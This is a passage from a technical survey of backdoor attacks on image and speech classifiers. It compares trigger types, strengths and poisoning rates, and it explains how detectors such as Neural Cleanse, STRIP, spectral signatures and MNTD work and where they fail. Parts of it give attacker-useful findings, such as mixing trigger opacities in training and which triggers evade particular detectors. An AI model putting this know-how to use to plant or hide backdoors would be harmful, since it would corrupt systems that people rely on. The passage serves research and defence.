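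Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest converting a trigger back to pixel values by multiplying it by σ and adding μ. This is correct for a pattern that replaces pixels. A pattern that is added to the image only needs to be multiplied by σ, because adding μ would brighten the whole picture.

### Norms of three common triggers

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) tested a certified backdoor detector on CIFAR-10 with a 2 × 2 noise patch, a noise blend with λ = 0.1 and a chessboard with a maximum change of 3/255. The norms of the first two triggers depend on the image. The estimates below assume that the noise and the original pixels are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so their average squared difference is 1/6.

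| Trigger | Calculation | Estimated L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 noise patch | √(12/6) | 1.4 |
| Noise blend, λ = 0.1 | 0.1 × √(3,072/6) | 2.3 |
| Chessboard that changes every pixel | (3/255) × √3,072 | 0.65 |
| Chessboard that changes every other pixel | (3/255) × √1,536 | 0.46 |

On a uniform mid-grey image, the patch would have a norm of about 1.0 and the blend about 1.6. On a black or white image, the norms would be 2.0 and 3.2. The blend has a larger norm than the patch in all three cases, although it changes each pixel much less. The chessboard has two possible norms because the original version only raised every other pixel, whereas later versions also darken the pixels in between.

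The researchers also adjusted the triggers for two datasets so that the network would learn them. For photographs of house numbers, they enlarged the patch to 3 × 3, which raises its estimated norm to 2.1. For traffic signs, they doubled the strength of the chessboard, which doubles its norm.

### Random triggers with a norm of at most 0.75

Xiang, Xiong and Li also wanted to test their detector on a wider variety of triggers, so they generated 50 attacks for each of four datasets. Each attack added one fixed random pattern v to all its poisoned images, with an L2 norm of at most 0.75. They drew the patterns as follows:

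- **Traffic signs (GTSRB):** each pixel had a 25% chance of changing, and each of its three colours then rose by a random amount of up to 12 levels.
- **House numbers (SVHN):** each pixel in the top-left 16 × 16 square had a 50% chance of changing, by up to 9 levels up or down in each colour.
- **CIFAR-10:** the pattern was a chessboard with a random strength of 1, 2, 3 or 4 levels.
- **TinyImageNet:** they used the same method as for house numbers.

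They then projected any pattern with a norm above 0.75 back to that limit. These ranges imply that typical trigger strength varied a good deal between datasets, even though all four had the same limit. A typical traffic-sign pattern has a norm of about 0.75 before projection, while a typical house-number pattern has a norm of about 0.4. The CIFAR-10 chessboards have norms from about 0.15 to 0.6 if they change every other pixel.

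The triggers are also less random than the name suggests. Completely random patterns were too hard for the network to learn on CIFAR-10, so the researchers used chessboards there. On every dataset, they generated new attacks until at least 90% succeeded and clean accuracy fell by no more than 2%. They poisoned between 7.8% and 15.3% of the training data, because lower rates often failed. The tests therefore cover patterns that a network can learn well, not all patterns with a norm below 0.75.

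### How clipping affects a chessboard

Clipping complicates the proof in *Checkerboard* that a one-pixel chessboard stands out most from natural images. With clipping, the average shift and the variation among triggered images both depend on the original images, so the exact best pattern can differ between datasets.

The paper therefore analyses a simpler case. Let α be the trigger's strength and let s, between −1 and 1, be the pattern's value at a pixel. The average change after clipping is:

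ψ(s) = average of [clip(z + α·s, 0, 1) − z]

The average is over the original pixel values z. ψ(s) never decreases as s increases, so the greatest possible contrast between two neighbouring pixels is ψ(1) − ψ(−1). A chessboard pattern gives every pair of neighbours this contrast.

Without clipping, the contrast is 2α. If pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, clipping reduces it to 2α − α², a loss of only 2% for a trigger of 10 levels. On a black background, clipping halves the contrast because the pattern can't darken pixels that are already black. It also reduces the trigger's L2 norm, by about 29% if the trigger changes every pixel.

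The result assumes that ψ is the same at every position in the image and that the natural variation between neighbours does not depend on the pattern. Photographs of varied scenes may come close to meeting these assumptions, but handwritten digits do not, because their corners are almost always black while their centres vary.

### L2 norm and signal-to-noise ratio

For added sounds, the signal-to-noise ratio is another way to state the trigger's L2 norm relative to that of the speech. The power of a recording is its average squared sample, which is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of samples n. For speech s and trigger t of the same length, n cancels:

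signal-to-noise ratio = 10·log₁₀[(‖s‖₂²/n) / (‖t‖₂²/n)] = 20·log₁₀(‖s‖₂ / ‖t‖₂)

One second of speech with 16,000 samples on a scale from −1 to 1 and a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1 has an L2 norm of 0.1 × √16,000, or about 12.6. A trigger at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels has the same norm, one at 10 decibels has a norm of 4.0, and one at 20 decibels has a norm of 1.3. A trigger with a norm of 0.75 is at 24.5 decibels, but it would be at 4.5 decibels if the speech had a tenth of the amplitude. A fixed norm therefore sets the same limit on added sound in every recording, while a fixed signal-to-noise ratio allows more added sound when the speech is louder.

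The ratio for a short sound also depends on the period over which the power is averaged. Fortier and colleagues' clicks last 220 milliseconds, or 3,520 samples at this sampling rate. If a click is as powerful as the speech while it lasts, the ratio is 0 decibels over those 220 milliseconds but 6.6 decibels over the whole second. Yun and colleagues adjusted the duration and volume of their triggers to reach a ratio of 10. The duration would affect this ratio only if they averaged over a longer period than the trigger.

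Fortier and colleagues matched the clicks to the average volume of the whole training set in their fixed-volume tests, so a click at "0 decibels" could be louder than the speech in a quiet recording. In their variable-volume tests, they scaled the click to each segment.

Clipping affects sound differently from images because silence lies in the middle of the valid range. A trigger can therefore shift the samples of a quiet recording in either direction, while it can only make black pixels brighter. In the example above, a moderate trigger would need clipping only at the loudest peaks.

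### Equal norms can look and sound different

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether norms predict what people notice. They showed participants photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change until they could just see it. The researchers recruited 68 people and analysed data from the 42 who passed all the attention checks.

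For the macaw, people noticed one adversarial pattern at a median L2 norm of about 1,049 levels. They didn't notice a change that brightened dark values and darkened bright ones by the same amount at every pixel until about 4,402. An L2 limit between these values would therefore allow an adversarial pattern that most people could see while excluding a uniform change that most could not.

The position of the changed values affected how visible they were, even when their number was the same. On the cat, the researchers altered 288 red values, either scattered at random or grouped around the eyes. People noticed the scattered changes at a median of 62 levels and the changes around the eyes at 37. Every changed value in a given image moved by the same amount, so the just-visible scattered pattern is about 1.7 times larger than the just-visible eye pattern in L1, L2 and L∞. The two patterns have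 the same L0 norm at any strength. No single limit in any of these norms matches what people saw in both cases.

The participants could compare each changed image with its original, which a person checking real inputs usually can't do, so the exact thresholds don't transfer to backdoor triggers. The mismatch between norms and visibility probably does. Sen and colleagues found that other measures didn't match people's judgements either, including structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and distances between a neural network's internal features. This weakens the evidence of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, who rely on two measures of these kinds to show that their scattered trigger is less visible than several earlier ones.

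*Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics* (2023) illustrates that the visibility of noise depends on the image, and that Euclidean distance captures this poorly. For example, the same faint pattern may be obvious in a clear sky but invisible in gravel.

Small movements cause the opposite problem, a large norm with little visible effect. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives slight shifts and rotations as examples. Suppose a 32 × 32 colour image is black on the left and white on the right. Moving the boundary by one pixel changes 96 values by 1, which gives an L2 norm of 9.8, or 13 times the limit of 0.75. Warping triggers also move parts of the image, so their L2 norm can greatly overstate how visible they are.

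The L2 norm of an audio trigger doesn't account for its frequency. As Krčo and colleagues note, people can't hear an ultrasonic trigger, but a tone with the same norm at an ordinary speech frequency could be obvious. The norm also doesn't account for masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one at about the same time.

Changes in timing can produce an even larger mismatch. The trigger in *GDBack* (2026) is an all-pass filter, which delays some frequencies more than others but leaves the strength of each unchanged. Such a filter can greatly change the samples. Delaying every frequency by a quarter of its cycle, for example, would produce a perturbation with √2 times the norm of the speech, a signal-to-noise ratio of −3 decibels. Yet in *GDBack*'s tests, three programs that predict speech quality gave the triggered recordings and clean speech similar scores.

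## How trigger type and strength affect attack success

A paper that introduces a new trigger usually reports a high attack success rate, but in a setting its authors chose. To compare two triggers fairly, a researcher has to use the same dataset, network, training schedule and poisoning rate for both, treat labels the same way, and change the input by the same amount. If one of these conditions varies, readers can easily mistake its effect for the trigger's.

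### When one condition varies

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, made an early attempt at such a comparison, and their 2022 revision covers eight attacks on image classifiers. They gave every attack a square trigger of the same size and opacity, let it cost at most three percentage points of clean accuracy, and averaged the results over ten models. The table shows five of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 square. Opacity is the mixing ratio λ, so 0.2 means a faint square. (The paper gives transparency instead, and its 0.8 corresponds to an opacity of 0.2.)

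| Attack | Success at opacity 1 | Success at opacity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets: a fixed pattern | 94.5% | 72.4% |
| TrojanNN: a pattern designed to activate chosen neurons | 100% | 91.5% |
| Reflection: a piece of another picture, as if reflected | 100% | 52.1% |
| Latent Backdoor: trains the network's internal features | 100% | 100% |
| IMC: optimises the trigger and the model together | 100% | 100% |

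Four of the five attacks have indistinguishable success rates with opaque squares, but the best and worst are 48 percentage points apart with faint ones. The table's order may be wrong, because the paper elsewhere reports 79.2% for faint reflections in what seems to be the same setting, which would put them above BadNets.

Using the same square for every attack also greatly changes some of them. A reflection normally covers the whole image, so a nine-pixel test provides little evidence about real reflections. The attack that Pang and colleagues call "Targeted Backdoor", after the paper that introduced blending, is a patch at random positions, so its success rate of 11.5% at an opacity of 0.2 is not evidence about whole-image blends. *TrojanZoo* compares ways of training a backdoor more than types of trigger.

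Opacity mattered more than size in these tests. Enlarging the square from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels raised most success rates by less than ten points, but most rates fell sharply once opacity dropped below 0.4. Abad and colleagues found a much stronger effect of size, but in most of their networks only a few layers were trainable.

The dataset can change the result even when the trigger seems stronger. On ten classes of ImageNet photographs, Pang and colleagues enlarged the faint square to 7 × 7 pixels, and only IMC had an attack success rate above 12%. The photographs are 224 pixels wide, so the larger square covers about 0.1% of the image, compared with 0.9% for a 3 × 3 square on CIFAR-10.

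Researchers also disagree about which networks are easiest to attack. In *TROJANZOO*, an early preprint of the same benchmark, Pang, Zhang and colleagues ranked ResNet as the most vulnerable, then DenseNet, then VGG. They suggest that the shortcuts between layers in ResNet and DenseNet carry the trigger's signal forward along with useful features. But Wu and colleagues found that patches worked especially well on VGG. Warps and other triggers that vary with the image worked less well there than on networks with such shortcuts, so a comparison on VGG alone would favour patches.

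The training schedule can also affect how triggers compare. Networks usually learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, and Wu and colleagues saw this with blends and stripes on CIFAR-10. With a small patch, the network learned the poisoned images more slowly than the clean ones, although the attack eventually worked well. Wu and colleagues think random changes to the images during training, such as shifts, disrupt the small patch. Stopping training early would make the patch look less effective than it is.

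Attack success also depends on which images the attacker poisons. Wu and colleagues report that success fluctuated widely when they repeated an attack with a different random selection of images, and that the selection method mattered more at a 1% poisoning rate than at 10%. Changing the labels of the poisoned images has an even larger effect, as Turner and colleagues showed when their simple clean-label attack, which left labels unchanged, failed.

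*BackdoorBench* controls more of these conditions than *TrojanZoo*. Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks at five poisoning rates on four datasets and four networks, and published the individual results on a leaderboard. On CIFAR-10 with no defence, most attacks succeeded more often as the poisoning rate rose. But the benchmark keeps each attack's own trigger settings, so it doesn't equalise how much the triggers change the input.

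### Changing strength between training and use

Most experiments use the same trigger in training and testing. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, varied the two separately. They trained a model at each of several trigger strengths, then tested every model at every strength. Their tests cover seven attacks in 13 versions, with strength defined differently for each type:

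| Trigger | Measure of strength | Range, from weak to strong |
|---|---|---|
| Square patch | Opacity | 0.2 to 1 |
| Small picture of a bomb, flower or Pokémon | Width in pixels | 2 to 10 (8 to 24 on large images) |
| Hello Kitty or noise blended over the image | Opacity | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Sine-wave stripes | Largest change to a pixel, in levels | 4 to 20 (8 to 40 on large images) |
| Reduced colour depth | Bits per colour | 8 to 0 |
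| JPEG compression | Quality setting | 90 to 10 |
| Warping | Strength of the distortion | 0.4 to 2 |
| One of three photo filters | Weight of the filtered image | 0.1 to 1 |

They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA, a set of face photographs 128 pixels wide. They sorted the faces into eight classes by whether the person was smiling, had a slightly open mouth and wore heavy makeup. The poisoning rate was 10% on CelebA and 5% on the other datasets. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on the rest.

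Their success rates appear to include images already in the target class, so a failed attack still scores about 10% on CIFAR-10, 28% to 30% on CelebA faces and usually less than 1% on GTSRB traffic signs. A score of 30% therefore means the attack failed completely on CelebA but partly worked on GTSRB.

The table shows success rates for the square patch on CIFAR-10.

| Opacity in training | Tested at 0.3 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 0.7 | Tested at 1 |
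|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.9% | 21.6% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| 0.3 | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 20.8% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 10.3% | 46.5% | 97.0% | 100% |

When the patch has an opacity of 0.2 in training, the network hardly learns the trigger, and using a stronger patch in testing doesn't help. A network trained at 0.3 learns the trigger well and also responds to every stronger version, but one trained at full opacity doesn't respond to a patch at 0.3. An attacker who expects the trigger to fade before it reaches the classifier therefore does better to train with a fairly faint one.

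Stripes follow the same pattern. A model trained on stripes with a change of 10 levels and one trained on a change of 20 both reached 96.5% attack success when tested at 20. When tested at 10, the model trained at 10 reached 66.3% and the model trained at 20 reached 19.8%.

Strengthening a trigger at test time does not always help the attack, though, and the clearest exception is size. Lin and colleagues trained a CelebA model with a flower 8 pixels wide. The attack succeeded on 99.8% of images with that flower and 99.5% with one 10 pixels wide, but only 37.2% at 12 pixels, and at 16 it did no better than a failed attack. They attribute this to the small overlap between the training flower and the enlarged one. Raising a trigger's opacity strengthens the same pattern, but enlarging it moves its edges and partly changes the pattern. A white ring gave similar results, but the Pokémon picture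 still succeeded more than 98% of the time at three times its training width.

Success with warping also rose and fell as the distortion increased, because the warp repeats in a cycle. JPEG compression worked poorly as a trigger on MNIST and GTSRB because it changed the small, simple images too little for the network to learn it reliably. When another network, EfficientNet, was trained with a patch at an opacity of 0.2, the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time at that opacity but only 62.0% of the time at full opacity.

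The pattern was the same across eight networks, but its extent varied. After training at full opacity, SimpleViT, a vision transformer, responded to a patch at 0.2 opacity in 70.2% of images, compared with 11.0% for ResNet-18. Lin and colleagues suggest that SimpleViT responded more often because it is much larger. They also found the pattern in models that locate objects or classify text, and in a small test with printed stickers and translucent pink plastic sheets. These physical triggers worked when they were stronger than the digital triggers used in training and failed when they were weaker.

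In 2024, Wu and colleagues varied the strength of blends and stripes separately in training and testing. They found that triggers stronger than those in training usually worked and weaker ones often failed. Lin and colleagues found the same in a later study, which they call the first systematic one of its kind. Their study covers many more types of trigger and examines the exceptions much more closely.

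Training with two trigger opacities made the backdoor less sensitive to opacity at test time. Lin and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, applying the square at an opacity of 0.1 to half of the poisoned images and 0.7 to the other half. Success was then at least 92.8% at every test opacity from 0.1 to 1, and averaged 99.1%. (The paper's abstract attributes the 92.8% to a mixture of 0.1 and 1, but its detailed results give 67.0% for that mixture.) For training at a single opacity, the paper's figures are 10.6% at worst and 84.7% on average, but these leave out training opacities below 0.4. Training at 0.3 alone averaged 90.4%, so mixing improved the average less than the paper's figures imply. Mixing did improve the worst case, since no single training opacity kept success above 17% across the whole test range.

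### Why training strength sets a threshold

To explain these results, Lin and colleagues looked for the neurons that carry the backdoor and measured how strongly they responded. The stronger the trigger in the test images, the more the responses differed from those to clean images. But for a given test image, the difference was smaller in a model trained with a strong trigger than in one trained with a faint trigger. On a map that placed images with similar internal responses close together, images with a full-opacity trigger formed a tight group, while those with a half-opacity trigger were more spread out, and some fell among the clean images.

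Lin and colleagues describe the failure on weaker triggers as overfitting, meaning that the network has adapted too closely to the strong trigger in its training data. A simpler explanation is that the network learns a threshold for trigger strength. It is trained only on clean images and images with the full trigger, so it learns a boundary somewhere between the two, and no training example determines how it should classify an image with half a trigger.

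The results for the square patch on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation well. If the boundary were halfway, attacks would succeed about 50% of the time when the test opacity was half the training opacity. The success rate was 43.4% for a patch trained at 0.6 and tested at 0.3, 53.8% for 0.8 and 0.4, and 46.5% for 1 and 0.5. For the Hello Kitty blend and the stripes, the boundary was closer to two-thirds of the training strength.

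A threshold also explains why mixing opacities in training works. The examples at an opacity of 0.1 force the network to move the threshold below 0.1, and the stronger examples make the pattern easier to find. The attack failed with the faint examples alone. A threshold can't explain the results for the enlarged flowers, because those triggers differ from the training trigger in more than strength.

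### Images, sound, text and graphs

Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, varied trigger size, trigger position and the number of poisoned examples in four kinds of data, including graphs, which describe things and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The table summarises their results for attacks that change labels.

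| | Images | Sound | Text | Whole graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Randomly coloured square | 7 kHz tone | Unusual words | A small added graph |
| Size | 4 × 4 to 12 × 12 pixels | 20 to 80 milliseconds | 1 to 4 words | Number of points |
| Effect of a larger trigger | Higher success | Higher success | Higher success | Higher up to 5 points, then slightly lower |
| Effect of position | Small | Small in a convolutional network; end best in an LSTM | End best in one of two networks | Does not apply |

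The image tests used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The sound tests used Speech Commands with 10 or 30 keywords. For both images and sound, larger triggers and more poisoned examples raised attack success until it approached 100%, and accuracy on clean inputs barely changed. The share of training data that had to be poisoned was also similar. Attacks on images reached 100% success with 300 poisoned examples, or 0.6% of the training data. Attacks on the convolutional network for ten keywords reached almost 100% with 100 poisoned clips, or about 0.7%.

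Clean-label attacks were much harder with both images and sound. They failed with sound, except that long tones helped slightly in one network. On Fashion-MNIST they worked poorly even with a 12 × 12 square, which covers 18% of the picture, but they worked considerably better on CIFAR-10. Koffas and colleagues think this is because the trigger in a colour image has three channels and so contains more information. The datasets also differ in other ways, and clothing may be easier to recognise without the trigger.

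The results for position apply only to triggers that stay in the same place in training and testing, so they don't contradict the experiments in which a patch or tone stopped working after it was moved.

The sound tests also help to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of the poisoning rate. Koffas and colleagues used nearly the same rates with 10 and 30 keywords, but the larger 30-keyword dataset had 137 to 547 poisoned clips instead of 50 to 200. The attack on the LSTM worked better with 30 keywords, and they suggest this was because there were more clips. That would support the view that the number matters more than the rate, although the task and the amount of clean data also changed.

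These patterns do not fully extend to text and graphs. In text, the attack on the simplest network never exceeded 80% success. That network averages its responses over the whole passage, which dilutes a trigger of a few words. When the task was to classify single points in a graph instead of whole graphs, a larger trigger made no clear difference to success. These attacks succeeded only 72% to 92% of the time, even though they poisoned 15% to 20% of the training data, far more than the attacks on images and sound.

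### Strength, poisoning rate and clean accuracy

An attacker can partly make up for a faint trigger by poisoning more examples. In Lin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a square with an opacity of 0.2 in both training and testing succeeded on 13.3% of images at a 5% poisoning rate and 70.7% at 10%. At an opacity of 0.3, the same increase raised success only from 98.7% to 99.7%. Poisoning rate therefore matters most for triggers that the network can barely learn. This is why Xiang, Xiong and Li needed high rates for their small L2-bounded patterns.

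In tests by Lin and colleagues, weaker triggers also generally reduced clean accuracy more, though the loss was less than two percentage points at every strength. They reason that the network can detect a strong trigger with little effect on its main task. When the trigger is very faint, a poisoned picture of a cat labelled "truck" is nearly the same input as an ordinary cat picture with the wrong label. Fitting such examples can shift the network's boundary between real cats and real trucks.

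Pang and colleagues varied the share of triggered examples to measure the trade-off between attack success and clean accuracy, and found that a small loss of accuracy often came with a large gain in success. They rescaled both quantities to run from 0 to 1 for each attack, so their curves show the shape of the trade-off but not how many points of accuracy are lost for a given gain in success. With heavy poisoning, the loss can be substantial. In the study by Koffas and colleagues, one graph attack that poisoned 20% of the training data reached about 99% success but lowered clean accuracy by four to five points.

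More poisoning can also make a backdoor easier to remove. Wu and colleagues retrained backdoored CIFAR-10 models on a small set of clean images and found that attack success after retraining first rose with the poisoning rate, then fell sharply. Before retraining, a model poisoned at a 5% rate by one clean-label attack classified 99% of the clean images correctly, so retraining changed it little. At a 10% rate, the model classified only 92% correctly, so retraining changed it more and disrupted the backdoor.

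### Ranking triggers when most succeed

Success rates near 100% are a poor basis for ranking triggers. On a test set of 10,000 images, the difference between 99.9% and 100% is ten images, and another training run could easily reverse it. Real differences appear at lower strength. In Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, 10-pixel-wide pictures of a bomb, a flower and a Pokémon succeeded 97.8%, 98.1% and 99.9% of the time. At 2 pixels wide, the Pokémon still succeeded 79.1% of the time, while the bomb and flower succeeded 12.8% and 13.6% of the time, hardly better than a failed attack.

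Differences in magnitude can also make a ranking of trigger types misleading. At the highest strengths tested, the noise blend succeeded on almost 100% of CIFAR-10 images and the stripes on 96.5%. But the noise blend had an L2 norm of about 6.8, more than twice the stripes' 3.1, assuming noise and pixel values are uniformly distributed. At nearly equal norms of about 2.3 and 2.2, noise succeeded on 88.3% of images and stripes on 86.8%, which narrows the gap from about 3.5 percentage points to 1.5.

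Differences between triggers are easier to see at lower success rates, but those rates also vary more between runs. Two of Lin and colleagues' experiments seem to use the same network, dataset and 10% poisoning rate, with a patch that is fully opaque in training and half opaque in testing. The success rate was 51.3% in one and 75.8% in the other. It would be more reliable to compare the strength, or the number of poisoned examples, that each trigger needs to reach a fixed success rate such as 90%, and to repeat the training several times.

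Two triggers with equal attack success can differ in how well their backdoors survive defences. In *BackdoorBench*, most defences easily removed the patch backdoor, but the blended backdoor resisted most of them on all four datasets. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend the blended trigger, one of the oldest, as a strong baseline for testing new defences.

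## How trigger type affects the detection of backdoored models

A defender who checks a finished model without an example of the trigger has to look for side effects of the backdoor, and every detector that does this makes some assumption about the trigger. Xu and colleagues tested their detector on patches, blends and inserted sounds, and compared it with four earlier detectors whose assumptions differ considerably.

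### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is based on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target label. A pattern that makes a clean model classify every picture as a "truck" normally has to be large. If the model has a backdoor with "truck" as its target label, a pattern no bigger than the trigger is enough.

The detector takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest patch that sends all the defender's clean images to that label. It then checks whether one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest. If δᵢ is the smallest change that sends every input to label i, and the trigger T has target label t, the expected pattern is:

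δₜ ≤ size of T ≪ smallest δᵢ among the other labels

Suppose a ten-class model needs a patch of 60 to 90 pixels to misclassify images as any of nine labels, but only 8 pixels for the tenth. Because the tenth label is an outlier, the detector flags the model and identifies that label as the target.

Detecting a backdoor by reverse-engineering its trigger works only if the trigger is small, affects every class and leads to one label. An all-to-all backdoor has no single target label for the detector to find. The detector also cannot find an outlier in a model with only two classes. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) add in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such searches assume a fixed pattern of pixels, so they miss triggers that change an image's style.

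### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Two other detectors search the training data for poisoned examples. Both use the network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before it outputs a label.

Activation clustering, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), relies on the network using different features to assign the same label. The network labels a real truck "truck" because of the truck's features, but it labels a poisoned image of a cat "truck" because of the trigger, and the cat's features remain. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, collects the features of all examples with a given label, and reduces them to a few dimensions. The defender then uses the k-means algorithm to divide the examples into two groups by distance.

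Since k-means always produces two groups, even from clean data, the defender also has to measure how distinct they are. One measure is the silhouette score, which compares each example's distance from its own group with its distance from the other. Tao and colleagues tested this measure with triggers that already worked on normally trained models. Scores for clean image sets overlapped heavily with scores for sets that included triggered images, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with triggers. These triggers probably exploit features that the network had already learned for the target class, so clustering would have little to separate.

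Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction that separates the poisoned examples. For each label, they subtract the average feature vector and find the direction v along which the remaining vectors vary most. With R(x) for the features of example x, its outlier score is:

score(x) = ((R(x) − average R) · v)²

They discard the examples with the highest scores and train the network again. The method assumes that the poisoned examples are a minority of their class and lie far from the clean ones. Tran and colleagues prove that it can separate the two groups if:

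‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here the two μ's are the groups' average features, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half. The condition is met if the averages are at least about 11σ apart when 5% of the class is poisoned, or about 5.5σ apart when 20% is poisoned. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constants.

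Experiments on CIFAR-10 used a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. One experiment added pictures of planes with one grey pixel to the "bird" class. The largest singular value of the class's features, which measures their spread in the direction where they vary most, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. Detection based on these features removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images. The same method failed when applied directly to pixel values, because the network has to amplify the trigger before the method can find it.

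Clustering can still miss a subtle trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the features of poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel. Tran and colleagues did find a trace of such triggers, so whether a small patch is detectable can depend on how the defender examines the features.

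### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, check each input as it arrives. They superimpose various other images on it and watch how the model's predictions change. A picture of a cat mixed with a ship, then a dog, then a truck should produce varied answers, whereas a picture with a trigger should keep producing the target label. They measure the variation as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

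Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to label i. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 1/4, the entropy is 2 bits, and if it is certain of one label, the entropy is zero. The detector flags unusually low entropy.

STRIP assumes that a trigger keeps working when another image is overlaid on it. This assumption is particularly at risk of failing for faint blended triggers, because weakening a trigger often stopped it from working in tests by Lin and colleagues. STRIP also needs the trigger to lead to one label whatever else the image contains, so it has trouble with all-to-all backdoors, where the label still depends on the underlying image.

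### Training a classifier to recognise backdoored models

Xu and colleagues tried to avoid choosing in advance which side effect of a backdoor to look for. In their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), the defender trains thousands of small shadow models, some clean and some backdoored, on the same task as the suspect model. The defender then trains another classifier to tell the clean ones from the backdoored ones.

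For each backdoored shadow model, the defender picks a mask, a pattern, a mixing ratio, a target label and a poisoning rate at random. About a fifth of the triggers cover the whole input. The rest are small, and three-quarters of these are partly transparent. The defender varies the triggers because they don't know which one a real attacker would choose.

The defender then gives every shadow model the same ten inputs, called queries. In a ten-class task, each model outputs 100 numbers in total, and a two-layer network learns to predict from these whether the model has a backdoor. The queries start as random noise. The training algorithm can calculate how a small change in a query affects the final error, so it can adjust the queries and the two-layer network together. Without this tuning, detection AUC fell by as much as 30%.

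The defender can check a suspect model using only its outputs on the ten tuned queries, without access to its weights or training data. The queries don't have to contain the actual trigger, but the method assumes that the random triggers leave traces in the shadow models similar to those a real attacker's trigger would leave.

Preparing MNTD for MNIST took about 14 hours on one graphics card, but checking each model then took less than three milliseconds. Neural Cleanse needed no such preparation and took 57 seconds per model, so MNTD saves time only when checking more than about 860 models.

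### The comparison of images and speech

Xu and colleagues tested all five detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ten words from Speech Commands. They gave the attacker half of each training set and the defender a separate 2%. The attacker trained 256 backdoored models for each type of trigger on each dataset, and each dataset also had 256 clean models. The image classifiers were small convolutional networks, and the speech classifier was an LSTM that received spectrograms.

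| Setting | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Patch or inserted sound (λ = 1) | Square of 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels, random position | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2 seconds, random position |
| Blend (λ = 0.05 to 0.2) | Whole image | Whole clip |
| Pattern | Random values from 0 to 1 | Random values from 0 to 0.2 |
| Poisoning rate | 5% to 50% | 5% to 50% |

Most of the attacks worked almost perfectly. The exception was the blend on CIFAR-10, which also reduced clean accuracy the most.

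| Dataset | Accuracy of clean models | Patch or insertion: clean accuracy | Patch or insertion: attack success | Blend: clean accuracy | Blend: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.47% | 98.35% | 99.76% | 98.24% | 99.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.34% | 61.23% | 99.65% | 59.52% | 89.92% |
| Speech Commands | 83.43% | 83.20% | 98.66% | 83.56% | 98.82% |

The next table gives detection AUC. The one-class version of MNTD uses only clean shadow models and flags any model that looks different from them.

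| Detector | MNIST patch | MNIST blend | CIFAR-10 patch | CIFAR-10 blend | Speech insertion | Speech blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 73.27% | 78.61% | 85.99% | 74.62% | 79.69% | 82.86% |
| Neural Cleanse | 92.43% | 89.94% | 53.71% | 57.23% | 91.21% | 96.68% |
| Spectral signatures | 56.08% | 50% or less | 88.37% | 58.64% | 50% or less | 50% or less |
| STRIP | 85.06% | 66.11% | 85.55% | 81.45% | 89.84% | 85.94% |
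| MNTD, one-class | 61.63% | 50% or less | 63.99% | 73.77% | 87.45% | 85.91% |
| MNTD, full | 99.77% | 99.99% | 91.95% | 95.45% | 99.90% | 99.83% |

Blended triggers are not always harder or easier to detect than pixel patches or inserted audio. On CIFAR-10, the AUC of spectral signatures drops from 88.37% for patches to 58.64% for blends. On speech, the AUC of Neural Cleanse rises from 91.21% for insertions to 96.68% for blends. STRIP does worse on blends in all three datasets, as one would expect if its overlays weaken faint triggers. Full MNTD, however, does slightly better on blends than on patches in CIFAR-10.

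Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. All 12 figures for Neural Cleanse and STRIP are, to rounding, values that a test on 32 backdoored and 32 clean models could produce, so Xu and colleagues may have run these slower detectors on fewer than 256 models of each kind. With 32 of each, an AUC near 90% has a standard error of about four percentage points, and the rise for Neural Cleanse on speech would be weak evidence. Xu and colleagues found a much larger reversal in their tests on electricity-meter records, where activation clustering scored 56.14% when the trigger replaced a few hours of readings and 93.48% when it was a blend.

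A trigger's detectability also does not simply follow its L2 norm. If pixels and patterns are independent and uniformly distributed, the CIFAR-10 patches have norms of about 1.4 to 3.5 and the blends about 1.1 to 4.5, so the ranges largely overlap. In a speech clip with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, the insertions have norms of about 4.3 to 8.6 and the blends about 1.0 to 3.9, but no detector in the table has an AUC more than four points higher for insertions than for speech blends.

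### Why the older detectors did badly

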